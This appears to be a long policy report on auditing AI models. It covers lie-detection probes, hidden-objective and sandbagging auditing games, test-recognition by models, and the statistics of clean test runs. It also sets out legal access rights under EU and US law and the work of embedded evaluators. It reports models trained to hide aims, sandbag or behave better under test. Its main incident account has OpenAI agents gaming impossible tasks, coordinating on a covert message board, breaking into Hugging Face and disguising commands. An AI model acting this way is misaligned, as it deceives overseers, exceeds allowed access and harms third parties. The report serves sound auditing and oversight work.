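An AUROC of 0.98 is not an accuracy rate. A detector with that score might catch 93 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 7 percent of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. The detector would flag 93 of them along with nearly 7,000 honest replies, so only about one flag in 76 would be correct. An auditor could use such a tool to decide which conversations to read, but its flags alone would not be enough to conclude that a model had lied.

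Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data. In the first, the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, it picks the wrong option when a user with harmful intent asks for a single-letter answer. In the third, it describes its character as the opposite of what it normally claims. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the single-letter lies, the probes for Meta's Llama and Mistral's model did no better than guessing.

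More resources sometimes lowered the scores. Extra transcripts slightly reduced the average score on unfamiliar lies whenever the probe also had hidden layers. On the single-letter lies, the score was highest with output probabilities, and adding the hidden layers lowered it slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes fitted the lies they had learned from too closely. The researchers calculated the hidden layers with the secret instructions still in place, so a probe could partly have learned to recognise a model that has been *told* to lie. Llama's results fit this explanation, because its probes lost least on the lies about character, where the instructions can also tell the model to lie.

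This weakens the comparison between 0.92 and 0.90. The comparison holds for an auditor who already has labelled examples of the lie in question, but an auditor worried about deception usually doesn't know what form it will take. The experiment is good evidence that internals contain useful information, but much weaker evidence that an auditor with access to them would catch a new kind of lie.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for auditing should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. That is sensible, but more of one cannot always make up for less of another. For example, a developer could offer a million queries in place of internals, which would be generous in a fairness audit but might be worthless against a carefully swapped answer. Their tests cover only three tasks and leave out weights, training data, documents and the length of the audit.

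### The hidden-objective game

Finding a problem that nobody has described in advance is closer to what safety auditors do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with a game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams that didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only an API.

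The result favours deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and that team might have lost for other reasons. The winners also had two advantages at once. A person who knows the answer can't play again, so Anthropic later had AI agents repeat the game many times. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13 percent of the time and often failed because it got stuck on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42 percent. The most useful tools let agents read the model's activations and search its training data. Part of the human teams' success may therefore have come from outside-the-box access, which none of the experiments by Goyal and colleagues measured.

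AuditBench tests whether such findings hold more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They trained the models not to confess and gave an AI agent different tools to investigate them. The agent had ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools were black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. One gave the audited model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Another made the audited model write the user's side of the conversation, and raised the rate to 53.2 percent. White-box tools helped on some models, but they made the agent slightly worse on average on the models trained most strongly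 not to confess.

One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

This is evidence against the idea that access to internals always gives a better audit. It shows less about what internals contain, because the agent often failed to use what the tools gave it. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and a tool pointed to features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The successful black-box tools also need more access than a chat window gives, because the user must be able to remove the chat format or write the model's first words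 for it. For some hidden behaviours, nearly every tool failed. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Permission to retrain a model may matter more than permission to look inside it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had to identify models that were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. The auditors correctly classified only one of five models when they could prompt the models and read their activations, and two of five once they could also train them, both worse than guessing. But training a model on a single correct answer to a test question always brought out its full ability. This solves the more urgent problem of measuring the ability, although some honest models also improved and so looked as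 if they had been sandbagging. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that retraining a small part of a model can also expose hidden behaviours when the auditor doesn't know what triggers them, but it did not compare this with other audit methods.

### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose an auditor with only black-box access runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. If the model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, since any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 tests.

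After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The system could therefore still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show this. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million clean tests. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

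Kaur (2026) uses this arithmetic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* both to defend and to criticise safety tests. If a model fails once in 100 tries, an auditor needs 299 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails once in 1,000 tries, the auditor needs about 2,995. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. Such tests can provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

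The calculation also assumes the tests are independent, but test designers often write many versions of the same question. Suppose the 3,000 tests come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, leaving the equivalent of about 880. The bound then rises to roughly 3,400 failures per million uses. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate, but such correlation always raises the bound.

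One stronger test can provide as much evidence as thousands of weaker ones. If an expert attack succeeds 90 percent of the time on a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time on an acceptable one, an unsuccessful attack cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, an auditor would need about 4,400 single prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence when the dangerous model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often. The attack's success rates are illustrative, and a real auditor would have to measure them on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. Access to gradients or permission to retrain the model can reduce the number of tests needed if it makes each attack much more likely to succeed on a dangerous model than on an acceptable one.

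Even a perfect set of independent tests covers only the conditions tested. Kaur points out that without some reason to think the tests resemble real use, a clean run places no upper limit on failures in use. The limit of 1,000 in a million holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does with its users.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may break that condition. In May 2026 Apollo Research, working with AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, argued that this makes white-box access necessary for audits concerned with losing control of AI systems. They cited published test results in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta wrote that they might be in a test, and evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested, including the experiment in which researchers edited o3's reasoning. Anthropic similarly found that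 some kinds of bad behaviour became more common when it suppressed the activation patterns linked to recognising a test in two of its models.

Reading a model's reasoning reveals only some of the cases in which it recognizes a test. When Anthropic analyzed activations, it found signs of test recognition in 16 percent of cases where the model never mentioned it. Apollo expects more capable models to become better at concealing this recognition. It therefore wants evaluators to assume that models always recognize tests and that this always affects black-box results.

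Apollo asks that evaluators get at least the model's raw reasoning, permission to retrain it and versions with weaker safeguards. It also asks that they get activations by default when there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or hides its abilities. Apollo's rule that insiders and outsiders get equal access would also cover any method a developer has for suppressing the model's recognition of tests.

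The evidence shows that a good black-box result may be misleading, but not that every such result is, so "always" is better read as a cautious rule for auditors than as a finding. Apollo also says that training can hide a signal in activations less easily than one in a model's answers. This is plausible for a model that picked up its habits by accident, but the British game shows that it may not hold against a developer who is trying to cheat. In that game, the team that built the models gave some of them harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, which caused false alarms in the probes.

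Making tests more realistic is another possible remedy. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code that real coding systems use. Their measure of how well the test conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. This approach requires access to those materials but not to the model's activations. Models still had ample opportunity to notice the difference, however, and their rate of cheating on the tasks did not change significantly. Recognising the tests may have had little effect on cheating, or the tests may still have been too easy to recognise.

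Suppressing the model's recognition of the test avoids this difficulty, because the auditor can compare results from the same test with and without the suppression. A developer could offer this as a setting on its own servers without handing over the weights. But altering activations can itself cause strange behaviour. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. An auditor who sees worse behaviour under suppression should therefore also try an unrelated alteration of the same strength, to check that the change comes from the model no longer recognising the test.

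## Who has a right to inspect what

Auditors may know what access they need but have no way to get it. Sometimes a law requires the developer to open part of a system or its records. More often, auditors rely on a contract that the developer helped write and may decline to renew. Without either, the developer grants access voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time.

The table shows each party's access as of December 2026 under the EU's AI Act; California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models; and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. Each entry gives the basis for access, followed by the accompanying duty of secrecy. A dash means the party has no established access.

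| Party | The model | Internal documents, tests and data | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | EU: law, up to the weights; secrecy under the AI Act | EU: law; secrecy under the AI Act. California: law, summaries of some risk assessments; exempt from public-records requests | EU and California: law; same secrecy as for documents |
| Government testing body (US, UK) | Goodwill, usually under a voluntary agreement; secrecy as agreed | Goodwill; secrecy as agreed | – |
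| Private auditor | Contract; confidentiality clause. Law if the EU appoints the auditor; secrecy under the AI Act | Same as for the model | Contract; confidentiality clause |
| Academic | Contract: the public version, under its terms of use; usually no secrecy | Large platforms: law; data security and confidentiality. AI developers: goodwill; secrecy as agreed | – |
| Affected person | – | EU: law, an explanation of some automated decisions; no secrecy | – |
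| General public | Contract: the public version, under its terms of use; usually no secrecy | Law: published summaries; no secrecy | California: law, an anonymised yearly summary from 2027; no secrecy |

Among these parties, only the EU's regulator and the experts it appoints have a legal right to examine a leading model's internals.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act gives different audiences access to different information. Under the basic duties listed in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of general-purpose models must document them for the authorities and for firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, trace this arrangement to the principle of proportionality, because more sensitive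 information goes to fewer people, who must keep it confidential.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office and can also ask developers for more than they routinely provide. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act already requires, plus any other information it needs to assess the developer's compliance. It must state its purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A developer may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

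The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

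That wording left some doubt about how deep the access could go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) removed most of that doubt in July. Access may include the model's weights, the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. It may extend to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission must specify the access it wants and keep it appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The developer must not add technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

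The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging when it tests a model, if the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires this. This keeps the test questions from the developer, but the developer also loses its usual record of what outsiders did with the model, so it has to rely on the Commission's security and vetting of experts.

The same regulation lists factors for the Commission to consider when it judges an expert's independence, including shared owners or staff and any contract in at least the previous 12 months with the developer under evaluation or another developer. The organisations with the most experience of testing leading models mostly gained it under such contracts. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but the Commission will have to choose between experience and independence from the industry.

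The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, and the detailed regulation took effect eight days later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft and how much access they give outside evaluators. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

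The European Commission has used its legal right to ask about access that outsiders get only by contract. But the measures that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described to Euractiv were all requests for information, which are much less intrusive than requests for a model's weights. The Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

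### The duty of secrecy

*Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including the Commission and its experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it.

A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators have to meet a high and undefined standard while a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming confidentiality. The article's wording supports only part of this argument. Authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary", so a developer can dispute how much they need, which takes time. But a developer can't refuse a proper request under the article because the answer is secret, since the confidentiality rules govern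 what the recipient does with the answer.

The July regulation also makes vague claims of secrecy harder to sustain once the Commission has opened formal proceedings. The Commission can then make a developer justify its claims document by document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each deletion. If the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose material over the developer's objection, after giving notice, if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. These rules don't cover information the Commission gathers before proceedings begin, and the Oxford post's complaint is stronger there.

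Selective disclosure can also protect the developer. A company facing a fine needs to see the evidence against it, but some of that evidence may contain other companies' secrets. The regulation normally gives the full documents to a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. The accused company hires them to test the evidence on its behalf, but they are not allowed to share the documents with the company.

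The public has no equivalent access. The Commission could examine a model, including its weights, find a serious problem and be unable to publish much of the evidence.

### What the Code asks for

The AI Act gives private evaluators no access rights of their own. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice instead places duties on the developers that sign it, which the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, summarises in a table of the relevant appendices. Signatories must have independent outsiders with relevant expertise assess their models for systemic risk, and must give them adequate access. The evaluators must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality.

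A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't secure any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer initially judges whether either exception applies, and its own terms may be the reason no suitable evaluator accepted. The developer's commitment under the Code is to the regulator, not the evaluator, so an evaluator that is refused the model's activations can't use the Code to get them through a court. It can at most tell the AI Office, which according to Mätzler has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

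The AI Office is trying to define "qualified" and "independent" more precisely. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on both. An independent evaluator would be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A public score would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient evaluator unnoticed, but the plan is still a proposal. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, also covers evaluators who work inside a developer. It raises questions about what access they should have, who should grade them, and how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work. The AI Office will hold a workshop on these questions in January 2027.

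### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure instead of inspection. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

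When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

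The state gets slightly more information than the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are useful because outsiders may not know the models exist. But developers write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 gives the office no power to test the models. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

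Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
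- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Under the first definition, someone could steal a leading model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting either. OpenAI did notify the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to a headline linked by Euractiv. The EU's Code calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not they cause injury. California's narrow definition keeps the state from receiving too many minor reports, but it also excludes many near misses, which are often the best warning of a later accident.

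SB 53 partly compensates by protecting whistleblowers. A developer may not punish an employee who tells the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. This protection covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Engineers on other teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law. An outside evaluator who works at the company's offices isn't an employee, so this part of SB 53 doesn't protect them.

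New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, much sooner than California's usual deadline. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, which could give New York a more specialised regulator than California's emergency office. However, it still relies mainly on developers' own reports.

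### Access for researchers and affected people

Academics have no general right to examine an AI developer's models, but the EU has given them a right to examine the data of large online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the application and sends the platform a request that the platform must answer.

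To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must be able to keep the data secure, show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A platform can object within 15 days that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides.

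This procedure would address several weaknesses in AI auditing. A regulator vets the researcher, so the company can't pick a friendly one. A company that invokes trade secrets has to offer a substitute instead of refusing. Researchers have to publish, so the public also benefits from the access. But the article mainly gives access to platform data, such as records of what users saw. A similar law for AI models would probably have to make researchers work on the developer's servers, as Casper and colleagues proposed for auditors.

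Early results suggest that a legal right can take years to become usable. The route to non-public data opened only in October 2025. Platforms must also give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public, and most early enforcement has concerned this simpler duty. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for requesting public data too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, two years after opening the case.

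People affected by an automated decision have a narrower right under EU data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. If a company claims that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose. But the right covers only the decision about that person, and a single explanation wouldn't reveal whether a system treats a whole group badly.

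### Voluntary testing by governments

The British and American testing bodies have much less legal power than their official status suggests. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but no statute lets it demand a model. Its access depends on agreements with developers, which also control the timing. The American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department and also tests models by agreement.

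The US government has since sought broader commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that the audits are to be independent but that the Accord creates no binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force.

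Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since the Accord includes outside audits. But a company's promise to the president to undergo an audit doesn't give any particular auditor a right to inspect anything. Unless the Accord becomes law, each company can still choose its auditor and negotiate access.

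A separate framework, also voluntary, governs the government's reviews of certain powerful models before release, but the government has not published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials finished it by August 1, following an order Trump issued in June, and then previewed it to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House to ask for its release, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies while everyone else has to guess at the rules.

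The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite that agreement.

The testing centre's independence is also in doubt. In PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press cites sources who said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal reporting line gives political staff a chance to influence what the centre tests and when it reports, and leaves fewer records for anyone to check later, though it is not evidence that anyone changed a test result.

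### Who checks an inspector with secret rules?

A government has good reasons to keep some of its testing secret. Publishing its test questions could spoil the tests or help an attacker, and some of the methods may come from classified work.

These reasons apply much less to the rules of the review, such as which models qualify, how long the government has, what counts as a failure and who decides what happens next. A developer might tailor a model to fall just below a published cut-off, but the government could redact that number and publish the rest. Without seeing the rules, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding review or a token one, or whether two companies got the same treatment. The selected companies know more than the public about how their inspector works, which is the reverse of what an audit should achieve.

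The EU separates tests from rules more clearly. Its Commission can hide the tests even from the developer by having the logs switched off, but anyone can read in the EU's Official Journal what access it may demand and how it must judge its experts' independence. Developers can object to an expert and challenge a fine in court. These rules don't guarantee a good evaluation, since few outsiders will ever see the evidence, but they give outsiders a standard for judging the inspector's conduct.

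In the American case, the checks so far have been a records lawsuit, a coalition's letter and reporting by journalists with sources inside the government. These can expose a problem, but none of them provides a way to examine the tests. A legislative committee or an inspector general with the right clearance could read the confidential framework and a sample of results, then state publicly whether the centre had followed its own rules. The public would still have to trust someone, as O'Neill said it must, but it would no longer have to rely solely on the office that ran the tests.

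### Legal protection for uninvited research

Anyone can open an account and test a public model without special access, and researchers have found many flaws this way. But a developer's terms of use often forbid what testers do, such as trying to get past the safeguards. The developer can close the account, and a researcher may also worry about a lawsuit under American laws against computer hacking or breaking digital locks.

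In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers protect people who research their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting flaws. A legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue these researchers, and a technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend their accounts. Because a developer might use suspensions to silence critics, the paper suggests that independent bodies such as universities could approve researchers in advance, or that researchers could appeal against a suspension.

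A criminal who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Approving researchers in advance reduces this risk for the technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour can depend on conduct, so that anyone who published dangerous material or harmed users would lose its protection. A developer could also keep its strictest filters in place for everyone except approved researchers, though this would make some safeguards harder to test.

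A company's promise is still voluntary, even if a court might enforce it, and it doesn't bind prosecutors. Public protections are also incomplete. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But a later administration can change this policy, and it concerns security flaws, so a researcher who tests a chatbot for racial bias can't be sure that it applies. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI research from the law on digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change.

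That reasoning supports a statute on the terms of use. It could make them unenforceable against good-faith research, define such research to include work on bias and other harms as well as security, and provide a quick appeal against account suspensions. It could also extend whistleblower protection to outside evaluators, whom SB 53 leaves out. Even then, researchers would have only black-box access to the public version, so answering questions about a model's internals or a company's decisions would still require a regulator's powers or the developer's consent.

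## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In late July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to study how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. No law required OpenAI to let them in. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

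### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into software through a particular weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same server, and one of them began leaving messages there in the names of folders. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

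The three researchers received the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. This material changed the explanation of the attack. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they expected the program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, which it did not do. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) instead describes the attack as an attempt to get the answers to the test.

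OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, for six days in all. On the second visit, the researchers asked how OpenAI had put the data together and ran more experiments. On the third, they received a fuller set of transcripts. "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating, but until the third visit the researchers had thought it was a stage of one of the agents' projects. If the investigation had ended after two days, the report might have contained that mistake.

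The researchers worked on seven agreed questions, including the order of events, how the agents collaborated, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with their own records. OpenAI chose the dates, and Fortune (2026) reports that it asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. METR gives the agreed period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes.

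These limits mattered because some of the warning signs came before the agreed period. Jackson and Ford report that in late May, a month before it began, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. The researchers could explain in detail what the agents did in July, but it was not their job to find out why the company had missed its chances to stop them.

The researchers also couldn't query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues pointed out. They could read what it had written during the attack, but they couldn't put it back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it still took part. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In roughly 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts, the agents whose actions were recorded had successfully disguised some of their commands, though only on a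 small scale.

### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside testing has usually been tied to a product launch. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing did not manage risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it.

The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face incident might never have reached that stage. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A tester with a single copy of the model might have missed the problem anyway, because much of what happened depended on hundreds of agents finding a shared server.

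An embedded evaluator is an outside organization whose staff work inside the developer on its systems. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to employees. This lets them check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and notice problems that its own staff have overlooked.

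Some shorter projects had already let outsiders examine internal systems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood. Both exercises found weaknesses that were new to the companies or to the field. This is good evidence that inside access is useful even when narrow and brief, although such an exercise only examines the system the company has offered.

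### The September pledges

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He committed Anthropic to doing this even if no other company did, and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

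Mowshowitz recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on September 12 by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also made promises about outside assessment under the White House Accord.

### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR's access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This comparison is more useful than "employee-like" because employees in sales and those who train models may see very different things.

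Anthropic expects evaluators to study sensitive material that it keeps from the public and to publish reasoned conclusions about it. The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it, and deeper access can't remove uncertainty that the company's own experts share.

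Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test and attack models, assess their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is hard to repeat because other researchers usually can't get into the building to rerun a test.

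### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The four have separate jobs:

- Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months.
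- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training.

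The table compares these agreements with the Hugging Face investigation and Anthropic's arrangements. A dash marks a detail missing from the comparison.

| Evaluator | Staff and duration | Open to them | Who sets the questions | Who pays | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (Hugging Face incident) | Three people, six days | Message-board records; about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | No fee; about $400,000 in free API credits | On OpenAI's premises |
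| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Amodei pledged ongoing access | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | – | No fee, under METR's policy | Anthropic's equipment and workspace |
| Accenture at Anthropic | – | Planned access comparable to an employee's | Agreed areas: model tests, alignment, safeguards | Anthropic | – |
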